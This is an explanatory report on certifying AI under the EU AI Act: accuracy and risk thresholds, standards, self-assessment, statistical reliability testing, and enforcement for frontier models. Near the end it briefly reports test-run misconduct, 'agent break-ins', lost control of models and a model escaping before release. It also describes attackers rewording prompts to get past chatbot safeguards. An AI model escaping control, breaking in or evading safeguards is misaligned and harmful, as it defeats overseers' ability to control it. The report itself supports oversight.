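The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Article 9, as quoted in Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 9 risk management system*, requires that the risk remaining after the provider's measures be "judged to be acceptable", both for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The German electrical engineering association VDE explains that the provider makes this judgement and may not sell the system if the remaining risk is unacceptable.

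The Act does not specify who must find the remaining risk acceptable. The provider of a tool that screens applicants earns money from each sale, while the applicants it wrongly rejects bear the harm. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting "acceptable" through established principles, including the rule that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". In British safety law, this means reducing a risk until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. If a human check of every rejection were cheap and prevented many errors, the provider would have to add one, even if it already thought the risk was low. This is more demanding than asking whether the provider is satisfied, but people can still disagree about what is practicable. Another proposal would set a numerical limit on the probability of failure.

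Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Robustness means the system keeps working despite errors and unusual inputs, such as a CV with an odd layout. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but the article sets no minimum.

A single minimum accuracy would make little sense across all these products, because the same program could be accurate enough for one use but not for another. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 100,000 comparisons. A search of 1,000 faces would produce a false match about once in every 100 searches, while a search of a million faces would produce about ten false matches each time.

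The AI Act's flexible wording lets providers choose lenient tests. Suppose the maker of a CV-screening tool decides in advance that it may wrongly reject at most 5% of qualified applicants. The maker tries it on 1,000 people whom recruiters consider qualified, and it rejects 40, or 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 5.4%. The tool passes if the maker compares only the measured rate with the limit, but fails if the whole interval must be below the limit. Article 9 requires a "probabilistic" threshold but doesn't specify which rule to use.

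The overall rate can also hide differences between groups. If 50 of the 1,000 applicants are over 60 and the tool rejects five of them, the measured rate for that group is 10%. The interval runs from about 3% to 22%, which is too wide to show whether the tool treats older applicants worse. And if the recruiters who labelled the applicants were biased, a tool that copies their bias will look accurate.

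### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

Technical standards are supposed to turn these open terms into specific instructions. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, to write them. Once the Commission publishes a standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, Article 40 gives companies that follow the standard a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must presume they meet the legal requirements it covers unless there is evidence to the contrary. Companies may choose not to follow the standard, but must then show by other means that they comply.

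The presumption of conformity applies only to the requirements the standard covers. A standard for organising a risk assessment can make providers' work more consistent without setting a maximum level of risk. According to VDE, the planned risk-management standard, EN 18228, ranks safe design first, protective measures second, and information and training for users last. That would stop a provider from relying on a warning in the manual when it could fix the fault, but the provider would still judge the remaining risk.

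The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first standard to appear. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says it gives companies a clearer way to show they comply with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to July 2026 and its use as a harmonised standard to 14 October. The European Parliament's researchers found that the other standards were still in development that month.

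The only harmonised standard so far covers how a company manages its work. A provider that follows it gains no presumption that its product's remaining risk is acceptable under Article 9 or that the product's accuracy is appropriate under Article 15.

Standards can settle questions that legislators left open, so it matters who writes them and whether outsiders can follow the process. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

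### A CV-screening tool and a face-recognition system

The EU AI Act allows makers of CV-screening and credit-scoring tools to assess their own products. Article 43, as reproduced by Springlex, prescribes "internal control" for every Annex III category except biometrics. Under this procedure, the maker checks its own quality management system and documentation, and no outside body takes part.

For biometric systems, such as a program that identifies people from camera footage, the Act provides a second procedure, in which a notified body examines the provider's quality management system and documentation. A notified body is an organisation that a national authority has designated to carry out these assessments. It can inspect the training and test data, demand more tests, and run its own tests if the provider's are inadequate.

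The provider can choose between the two procedures only if it has applied harmonised standards, or official substitutes called common specifications, that cover the requirements. *Article 43 conformity assessment*, an online copy of the provision, lists the cases in which a notified body is compulsory, including when neither standards nor common specifications exist and when the provider has applied a standard only in part.

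| | CV-screening tool | Face-recognition system |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses it | The provider | A notified body, or the provider if it has fully applied the relevant standards |
| If standards are missing | The provider still assesses it | A notified body has to assess it, unless common specifications fill the gap |
| Who can run extra tests before sale | The provider | The notified body, if one is involved |
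| Result | The provider's declaration | The provider's declaration, plus a certificate if a notified body is involved |

If the biometric rules applied today, providers would have to use a notified body because the standards are not yet complete. Once they are, a provider that follows them in full can assess its own system. Publishing the standards would make the requirements clearer but could also reduce outside checking.

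A notified body gives a second opinion and can test the system, but it has to interpret the same open-ended terms as the provider. The provider usually chooses and pays the body, so the body has a commercial reason to be lenient, although the Act requires it to be independent. When police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, a public market surveillance authority does the assessment instead.

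Notified bodies also need expertise in the technology they assess. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, created separate designation codes for remote identification, biometric categorisation and emotion recognition. A body may assess only the types of system it is designated for. *EU AI Act conformity assessment*, an independent guide, advises providers to book early because these bodies have limited capacity and many providers face the same deadline.

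### The dates now in force

The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027. It also postponed the rules for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union said it did this because the standards were late and national authorities were being set up slowly.

The delay covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements they have to meet and the duties of providers. It doesn't cover the articles on notified bodies, standards and conformity assessment, but providers have no duty to certify their systems until the requirements apply. There is therefore no record yet of how many systems fail the procedure.

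Many products will avoid the procedure even after those dates. If a provider lawfully sells one unit of a system before the deadline, it can keep selling the same type and model without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. A CV tool that goes on sale in November 2027 could stay on the market unassessed for years. The exemption also gives its maker a reason to put off a redesign, including one that would make the tool fairer. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

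### Self-assessment and the threat of inspection

Critics object that most providers of Annex III systems will certify themselves. The company that profits from the product classifies it, chooses the metrics, sets the thresholds, runs the tests and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It can benefit from this without lying, by choosing a lenient threshold, meeting it and documenting everything correctly.

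Defenders of self-assessment reply that it still constrains companies. EU law already lets makers of many ordinary products assess themselves, and the AI Act requires companies to keep documentation that market surveillance authorities can later demand. These authorities can also investigate the system and order the company to correct or withdraw it. Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can obtain documents through the market surveillance authorities. A provider that breaches its duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

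The fines are a weaker threat to small companies, because their maximum is the lower of the two figures. A hiring-software firm with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. An order to withdraw its main product may worry such a firm more than the fine. The Omnibus extended the lower maximum to somewhat larger companies, which it calls small mid-caps.

Inspection also works better when failures are easy to notice. People can see that a lift door has closed too early, but a rejected applicant usually can't tell whether the software made a mistake, let alone whether it makes more mistakes about people of the same age or sex. Complaints will therefore miss many faults, and authorities will have to look for them by examining the test data or running their own tests. This requires expert staff, and in July 2026 the EU was still citing delays in setting up the national authorities.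 Without detailed standards, authorities will also find it harder to prove that a threshold the company chose and met was too lenient.

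## A proposal to certify AI by failure probability

The EU's AI Act leaves the provider of a high-risk system to judge whether the system's remaining risk is "acceptable". In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority instead set a numerical limit on how often a system may fail. A statistical test would then check the system against that limit. They take the idea from aviation, which has used numerical limits on failure since the 1960s.

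### Separating the limit from the measurement

In the proposal's first stage, the authority sets the highest acceptable probability of failure and the range of inputs to which it applies. For a camera, the range might cover a certain amount of glare or image noise. In the second stage, a tester calculates an upper bound on the system's failure probability within that range. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

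Levy and Perl separate the stages because no measurement can show how many failures a society should accept. They compare the choice to setting a speed limit. People know that some drivers who obey the limit will still crash, but they accept the risk because they also want to get around. An engineer can estimate how many deaths a higher limit would cause, but that estimate can't determine whether faster journeys are worth those deaths. AI developers often make this kind of judgement without stating it when they choose a training objective or decide that a product is ready.

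If the limit is public and fixed in advance, the people affected can contest it, and other testers can repeat the test with the same limit and range. A failing result would count against the certificate. Testing the system could not refute a record that a company held its risk meetings, because such a record doesn't describe how the system behaves.

The authority can still choose badly. For example, a certificate that covers only mild glare is of little use to somebody driving into a low sun. Levy and Perl acknowledge this danger and don't specify how the authority should deliberate, but they insist that engineers and developers can't set the limit alone.

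### Where aviation's one in a billion comes from

Aviation sets stricter limits for failures with worse consequences. Engineers use the ARP 4754 guideline to work out how critical each function of an aircraft is. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), gives the limit for each level of severity. A "major" failure, such as one that significantly increases the crew's workload, may happen at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. The limit is about once in 10 million hours for a "hazardous" failure and about once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) for a "catastrophic" one, which usually destroys the aircraft.

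British regulators derived the last figure from work on Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that a tenth came from the aircraft's systems. Systems should therefore cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. The regulators then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and divided the allowance equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

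The number thus came from an accident record and two rough assumptions. Many uses of AI have no such record, as Levy and Perl point out, so an authority would have to build agreement on a limit from scratch.

The FAA also warns that meeting the failure probability limit is not enough. With narrow exceptions, it prohibits designs in which a single failure could cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the manufacturer calculates that failure to be.

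### Three billion hours without a failure

Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, by the rule of three. That would take one unit about 340,000 years, or 10,000 units about 34 years. Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, for a limit of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. With 10,000 units on test, the expected wait for the first failure would be 114 years.

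For hardware, engineers can calculate such rates without observing them. If two independent units each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. The calculation doesn't work for two copies of a program, because both will make the same mistake on the same input. Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, according to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993).

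Aviation therefore relies on evidence about how engineers designed and built the software. The FAA accepts that exhaustive testing of a complex system may be impossible or impractical, and it refers manufacturers to standards such as DO-178. Under DO-178, developers must trace each requirement to the code and the tests that check it. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, an earlier edition was the main route to approval for airliner software for about two decades. The 2011 edition, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would be minor.

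None of these objectives is a measured failure rate. In a passage quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because there was not enough confidence in the available methods. Littlewood and Strigini note that the one-in-a-billion requirement does not apply to software faults.

Evidence about process has limits too. If all we know about a company's methods is that they have produced ten successful systems, Littlewood and Strigini would put the chance that the next system succeeds at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%. They conclude that even a good process combined with long testing supports only modest numerical claims.

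A neural network provides much less design evidence to inspect. No line of code makes it brake for pedestrians, because that behaviour depends on the many numbers it learned in training. Levy and Perl therefore propose sampling the system's behaviour instead of inspecting its design. They use aviation's failure probability without the evidence that aviation relies on for software, so certification would depend entirely on their statistics.

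### How RoMA estimates a rare failure

The statistics come from a method called RoMA, short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment. Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, designed it for image classifiers, which are networks that give each possible label a confidence score and choose the highest. The tester needs to see the scores but not the network's inner workings. For a picture that the network labels correctly, the method works as follows:

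1. Make many copies of the picture, commonly 1,000, and change each one slightly at random, keeping every change below a set size.
2. Run the copies through the network and record the highest score that each one gives to a wrong label.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If they don't, apply a Box-Cox transformation, which replaces each score x with (x^λ − 1)/λ, or with ln x if λ is 0. Software picks the λ that makes the result most nearly normal. If the scores still fail the check, stop without giving an answer.
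4. Use the mean and standard deviation of the scores to calculate how much of the curve lies above a cut-off, such as a confidence of 60%. That share is the estimated probability that a random change makes the network confidently wrong.

In one example, the highest wrong scores averaged 0.499, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The cut-off of 0.60 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean. Levy and Katz calculated that 95.91% of random changes would leave the score below the cut-off, which means a failure probability of about 4%. (In Levy and Perl, the symbol δ stands both for this cut-off and for the authority's acceptable failure probability, which are different quantities.)

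Using the curve requires far fewer samples than counting rare failures directly, but the estimate is reliable only if the curve has the right shape in a region where the tester has no data. A probability of one in a billion lies six standard deviations above the mean, while the highest of 1,000 samples usually lies a little over three. Scores can therefore pass the normality check and still depart from the curve further out. Confidence scores must depart from it somewhere, because they can't go above 1. Even if the curve has the right shape, a 2% error in the standard deviation, which is typical for 1,000 samples, can double an estimate of one in a billion.

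Normally distributed scores are also uncommon without a transformation. Fewer than 13% of the 10,000 pictures that Levy and Katz tested had them. With the transformation, the method gave an answer in 82% of cases in one experiment and about 90% in another.

### From one picture to a whole category

A regulator needs results for more than one picture. In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended the method to a sample of pictures from one category and averaged the results. They tested a network on 100 pictures from each of ten categories and found average robustness between 99.52% (cats and ships) and 99.91% (aeroplanes).

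Levy and colleagues used Hoeffding's inequality to allow for the small sample. For n independent values within a range of width R, the probability that their average exceeds the true average by more than t is at most exp(−2nt²/R²). Robustness scores lie between 0 and 1, so R is 1, and with 100 pictures and a margin of 5 percentage points the bound is 61%, which offers almost no assurance. They reported a figure below 0.16% for every category because they used a much narrower range, five standard deviations either side of the mean. But they estimated that range from the data, so it isn't a guaranteed limit on the scores.

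Levy and Perl write that a developer can use Hoeffding's inequality to calculate in advance how many samples a limit of one in a billion requires at 99% confidence. They don't give the number, which is about 2.3 billion billion pictures, each with its own set of altered copies. Counting failures would take far fewer trials if none occurred.

| Acceptable failure probability | Failure-free trials needed (99% confidence) | Pictures needed for a Hoeffding margin of the same size (R = 1) |
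|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 460 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 billion billion |

Levy and Perl concede that the inequality is very conservative and could keep a safe system from passing. The method could also pass an unsafe one, because gRoMA skips every picture that the network gets wrong before it is altered. The network in the 2023 experiment misclassified about 6% of ordinary test pictures, yet its robustness scores were all above 99.5%. A braking system could therefore miss a pedestrian in a clear picture without affecting its score. The result measures only how often a disturbance spoils a correct answer, although Levy and Perl describe it as an upper bound on the true failure rate. An authority would have to add the ordinary errors.

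### Checks against exact counts

For very small networks, formal verification can replace sampling. It either proves that no input within a given range makes the network fail or finds one that does. Researchers have used it on networks of about 300 neurons from ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Verification requires access to the network's internal parameters, and in the worst case computing time grows exponentially with the network's size. A related method, Exact Count, divides the range of inputs into ever smaller regions until each is entirely safe or entirely unsafe, then adds up the unsafe ones.

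Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) used Exact Count to check RoMA in *Towards Robust LLMs*. Exact Count finished on six small artificial networks, and RoMA's estimates were never more than one percentage point off. In the worst case, RoMA estimated that a network was robust to 45.56% of inputs when the true figure was 44.56%, which made the network look safer than it was.

Levy and Perl suggest that this agreement extends to the collision-avoidance networks, but Exact Count had not finished on any of the five after 24 hours. RoMA took 10 to 15 minutes for each and gave scores from 97.21% to 99.18%, which nobody has checked against an exact count.

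The six artificial networks failed on 11% to 95% of inputs. An error of one percentage point matters little at such rates, but it is 10 million times a limit of one in a billion. The comparison supports using RoMA to estimate common failures but doesn't test its accuracy on rare ones.

### The automatic-braking example

Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car that brakes automatically when its camera detects a pedestrian. They adopt aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour of operation and divide it among three disturbances: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise from an ageing sensor. To calculate the total risk, they multiply how often each disturbance occurs by the probability of failure when it does, then add the three results. Suppose the lens is scratched in one hour out of 1,000, and the system has a one in 10 million chance of failing in such an hour. Scratches would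 then use up a tenth of the limit.

That calculation shows an engineer which disturbance to work on first. But the example includes no measured failure rate, set of pictures or named network, so it doesn't show that any braking system can pass. Levy and Perl call the example a proof of concept and leave a test on a real system to future work.

The example also omits a conversion, because the limit applies to an hour of driving, while RoMA gives a probability for each altered picture. A camera that takes ten pictures a second takes 36,000 an hour. If any wrong answer counted as a failure, the limit for each picture would be about 3 in 100 trillion. In practice, one wrong picture may not stop the car from braking, and a pedestrian missed in one picture is likely to be missed in the next. Converting one rate into the other therefore requires a model of the whole braking system.

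### A chatbot instead of a camera

Levy and Perl proposed their method partly because chatbot tests are unreliable. They cite research in which small changes to a prompt's format made leading models switch between refusing harmful requests and complying with them 5% to 20% of the time. But the method is much harder to apply to a chatbot than to a camera.

The first difficulty is defining the range of inputs. For images, an engineer can limit how much each pixel may change, but text has no equivalent measure. Changing one letter turns "now legal" into "not legal" and reverses the meaning, while two requests can mean the same thing without sharing any words. People also ask chatbots about almost anything, so it is unclear what a representative sample of requests would contain.

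As one solution, Levy and colleagues replaced words with others of similar meaning. They tested two versions of a small language model that labels film reviews as positive or negative. The scores were normally distributed for 82% of sentences with one version and 75% with the other. When they introduced typing errors instead, the scores were not normally distributed even after the transformation. RoMA's estimate was still close, at 94.44% for the better version against a true figure of 94.61%, but the method could no longer guarantee that accuracy.

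Levy and Perl suggest two options when scores aren't normally distributed. One is to narrow the certified range to inputs whose scores are, and to state what the certificate leaves out. This is honest, but the certificate then covers only the inputs that suit the mathematics, and it may leave out typing errors that users will still make. The other is to test every input in the range, which works only for very small ranges. A sentence of 100 letters has 2,500 variants with one wrong letter, about 3 million with two and 2.5 billion with three.

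Chatbots are also harder to test this way because they write free text. The film-review model chooses between two labels, so it always has a highest wrong score, but a chatbot has no such score. A tester could ask another model to rate how harmful each answer is, but that model's mistakes would then affect the result.

Deliberate attacks are the most serious problem. RoMA assumes that disturbances occur at random, as scratches on a lens do, and Levy and Perl state that the certificate doesn't cover attacks. Somebody who wants dangerous instructions will keep rewording the request until it works, and can then share the wording with others. If one wording in a million gets past the safeguards, ordinary users will rarely encounter it, but an attacker with an automated search may find it in an afternoon.

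Levy and Perl accept most of these limits. They list general-purpose models among the open problems and call for a public guide to the systems and disturbances for which the method works. For other systems and disturbances, they recommend human oversight and provisional safeguards while research continues.

### Where the method fits

RoMA is best suited to a system with a narrow task, a fixed set of labels, and disturbances that engineers can describe, such as a camera that reads traffic signs. It can reveal weaknesses that don't show up in an overall average. In Levy and Katz's experiments, random changes caused the network to misclassify about 2.9% of cat pictures but only 0.6% of truck pictures. Levy and Katz suggest that a regulator could require a higher score for stop signs than for parking signs. Under the AI Act, such results could help a provider show that it met a "probabilistic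 threshold" set in advance. They wouldn't show that a system is fair, because a hiring tool that made the same biased decision every time could still pass.

An authority could also adopt the first stage of the proposal without RoMA. It could set stricter limits on failure probability for worse harms, as aviation does but China's 90% pass mark does not. Where the limit is modest, it could let testers count failures. For example, according to Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency may fail at most once in 1,000 demands. About 3,000 realistic trials without a failure would support, at 95% confidence, the claim that the software meets this limit.

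For the gravest harms, the right limit on the probability of failure may be far lower than any test can demonstrate. In that case, aviation's rule against single points of failure may be more useful than its numerical limit. For example, a regulator can check whether a car has a second, different way of detecting pedestrians without knowing exactly how rarely the camera fails.

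## European Union rules for the most capable general-purpose models

Levy and Perl want a public authority to decide how often an AI system may fail. For the most capable general-purpose models, the EU's AI Act leaves that decision largely to the developer. The Act requires the developer to test the model and reduce its risks, and a code of practice published in 2025 describes how. Since August 2026 the AI Office, a part of the European Commission, has had the power to check the developer's work and punish violations.

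### Which models count

The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including documented adversarial testing (red-teaming). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack. The article doesn't set a score that a model must reach in the evaluations.

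According to the law firm Steptoe's summary, Article 51 defines two ways for a model to enter this category. The first is to have capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Engineers usually estimate the number of operations by multiplying the number of parameters (the numbers the model learns) by the number of pieces of text it trains on, then by six. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion pieces of text needs about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. A model of the same size trained on 17 trillion pieces would be just over it, though the two might be equally dangerous.

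The second way is designation by the Commission, which can act on its own initiative or after an alert from its Scientific Panel. The panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* explains that the panel can issue an alert by simple majority, and that the criteria for designation include a model's size, its training data and its number of registered users. Designation lets the Commission apply the rules to a model that matches the leading models but was trained with much less computation.

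Developers must notify the European Commission when they develop a model with systemic risk. The Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that this duty covers open-source models, even though they are exempt from some of the Act's lighter duties.

### From identifying a risk to releasing the model

The Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, one of three separately written chapters, turns the requirements of Article 55 into a procedure. A developer that signs the code must write a safety framework, approve it at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy.

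The developer first identifies the model's systemic risks. It must always consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It must also look for others, such as threats to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios of how each risk could cause harm. A company therefore can't leave weapons out of its tests, as it could with China's question banks.

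The developer then sets criteria for deciding whether each risk is acceptable. For the four compulsory risks, it must define tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. The tiers must be "measurable" but needn't contain a number. Anthropic's two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons have this structure, though it is debatable whether "replacing rare experts" is measurable.

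The developer then evaluates the model. The evaluations can include benchmarks, red-teaming, simulations and trials of how much the model helps people, and they must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. The developer combines the results with other information, such as past incidents and expert interviews, to estimate how likely and how severe each harm is. The estimate can be a range of percentages and euros or a word such as "moderate".

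When the developer compares the results with its criteria, it must leave a safety margin for improvements after the test, tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, and safeguards that attackers might defeat. Suppose a tier begins at a score of 80, and users have typically got five points more out of a model than its testers did. The developer should then treat a score of 75 as reaching the tier. The Code requires an "appropriate" margin but gives no figure.

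If the developer finds the risks acceptable, it can proceed. Otherwise it has to hold back, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. This applies to development and internal use as well as release.

The developer explains its decision in a Model Report, which it must normally send to the AI Office by the time the model goes on the market. The report must give the reasons the risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold. If a developer is acting in good faith and sends an interim version, the Office can let it deliver the full report up to 15 business days late. In either case, people might already be using the model before the Office reads the justification.

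The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Such a small sample is unlikely to reveal rare misconduct. When Anthropic searched its records in July 2026, it found misconduct in 6 of 141,006 test runs. If those runs had formed a single evaluation, five random samples would have had about a 1 in 4,700 chance of including one of the six, and the Office would have needed roughly 55,000 samples for a 95% chance. The Office can ask for more samples. The developer must also hand over any transcript that matters for understanding a risk, but it can only do this for transcripts it has noticed.

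Developers must update the report when something materially undermines their justification, such as a serious incident, a new tool or further training. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, they must finish the new assessment before releasing that change. They must also update reports on their most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI emailed the Australian agency at least 29 days after recording the Medicare breach. The Code's deadlines would not have helped that agency directly, because they apply to reports to European authorities,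 not victims.

### Test quality and outside evaluators

The Code calls for "high scientific and technical rigour", which has three parts. The first, internal validity, means a result is accurate under the test conditions. Developers can demonstrate it with large enough samples, measures of statistical power, repeated runs under different conditions and safeguards against training on the test questions. They can also inspect transcripts in detail, which would have helped Anthropic and Irregular find the break-ins earlier.

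External validity means that a test's results are a good guide to behaviour outside the test. A developer can support this by documenting how its test environment differs from the real world. The third part is reproducibility, meaning that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

These demands address most of the statistical faults in published safety tests, but the Code lists the methods only as examples and sets no minimum number of prompts or maximum chance of passing an unsafe model. A developer who reports zero failures on AdvBench would have to explain why 520 similar prompts are enough, and the AI Office would have to judge the explanation. Quick automated checks during development don't have to meet the full standard.

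As well as testing the model itself, the developer must have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate it before release. It must include any available reports from them in the Model Report, without compromising confidentiality or the evaluators' control over publication. A developer can skip the outside evaluation if it can't appoint a qualified evaluator, or if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but it must justify using either exception.

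To qualify for the second exception, the new model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, and have no other known difference that materially increases the risk. The reference model must have completed the Code's procedure. A model that went on the market before the chapter was published in July 2025 is exempt from this requirement, unless there are reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

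The Code allows developers to ignore small gains in ability that don't materially increase the risk. Once a new model has completed the procedure, it can become the reference for the next model. Several small gains could then add up without any outside evaluation. The Code calls for a wide margin for measurement errors, but it does not limit the total change across a series of models.

After release, the developer must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it can't normally delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The "similarly safe" exception also applies here.

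### What signing changes

Providers must comply with Article 55 whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. According to the Commission's page on *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, with less paperwork and more legal certainty. A harmonised standard would protect them more, because meeting one gives a presumption of conformity. The Code states that following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. A provider that neither follows the Code nor meets a harmonised standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" under *Article 55* for the Commission to assess.

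The Commission's list had 21 full signatories in September 2026.

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, along with Mistral AI, Cohere, IBM, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, ServiceNow, WRITER, Pleias, LINAGORA, Fastweb, Domyn, Almawave, Dweve, Bria AI, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta |
| Signed only the Safety and Security chapter | xAI |
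| Refused to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, among others |

The safety chapter matters only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. Others signed for the chapters on transparency and copyright. Meta's refusal to sign doesn't exempt its models from the law, but Meta has to propose and defend its own way of complying.

### What the AI Office can do

The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The percentage sets the maximum for companies with a turnover above €500 million. The maximum fine for high-risk systems is the same.

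Article 92 lets the Office evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can do this to judge compliance when a provider's information isn't enough, or to investigate a systemic risk. Before August 2026, European officials depended on companies' goodwill for access to models. Pisonero Hernández reported for Agence Europe that Anthropic had offered its Mythos model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency.

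*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755*, adopted in July 2026, allows the Commission to demand a model's source code, its parameters and every kind of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the Commission's use of the model, so that the provider can't see the test questions and train its model on them. China's self-assessment lacks this protection.

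The Commission can choose outside testers through an open call, keep a standing list of them or appoint members of the Scientific Panel directly. It must consider their ties to AI companies, including any contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to a choice, but the Commission makes the final decision.

If the Office finds a problem, the Commission can require the provider to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Providers don't need EU approval to release a model, but in urgent cases the Commission can block a release before it opens formal proceedings, if there is a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the law. Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must give the provider at least 21 days to respond to its preliminary findings.

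### Enforcement since August 2026

Article 55 has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). They went to more than 30 companies (GRIP, *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) lists the subjects: protection against model theft, access for outside evaluators, what companies do about evaluators' recommendations, and monitoring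 after release.

After the agent break-ins, European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said on 11 September that in extreme cases "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission convened a special meeting of its Scientific Panel on 9 October to discuss incidents in which people lost control of models.

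Days later, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), an account of the same report, says both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

The investigation may depend on when the Act begins to apply to a model. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers these incidents because they happened during testing. But Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. If these lawyers are right, the strictest European duties would not cover a model that escapes before release, even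 if it does great damage.

The Commission had announced no fine, recall or result of an Article 92 evaluation by early December. The AI Office's staff is small for the task. A Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) puts it at 145, of whom 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that campaigned for early enforcement, wants the Office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. The Office also faces political pressure, since President Trump threatened retaliation when the EU announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law.

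### Who sets the pass mark

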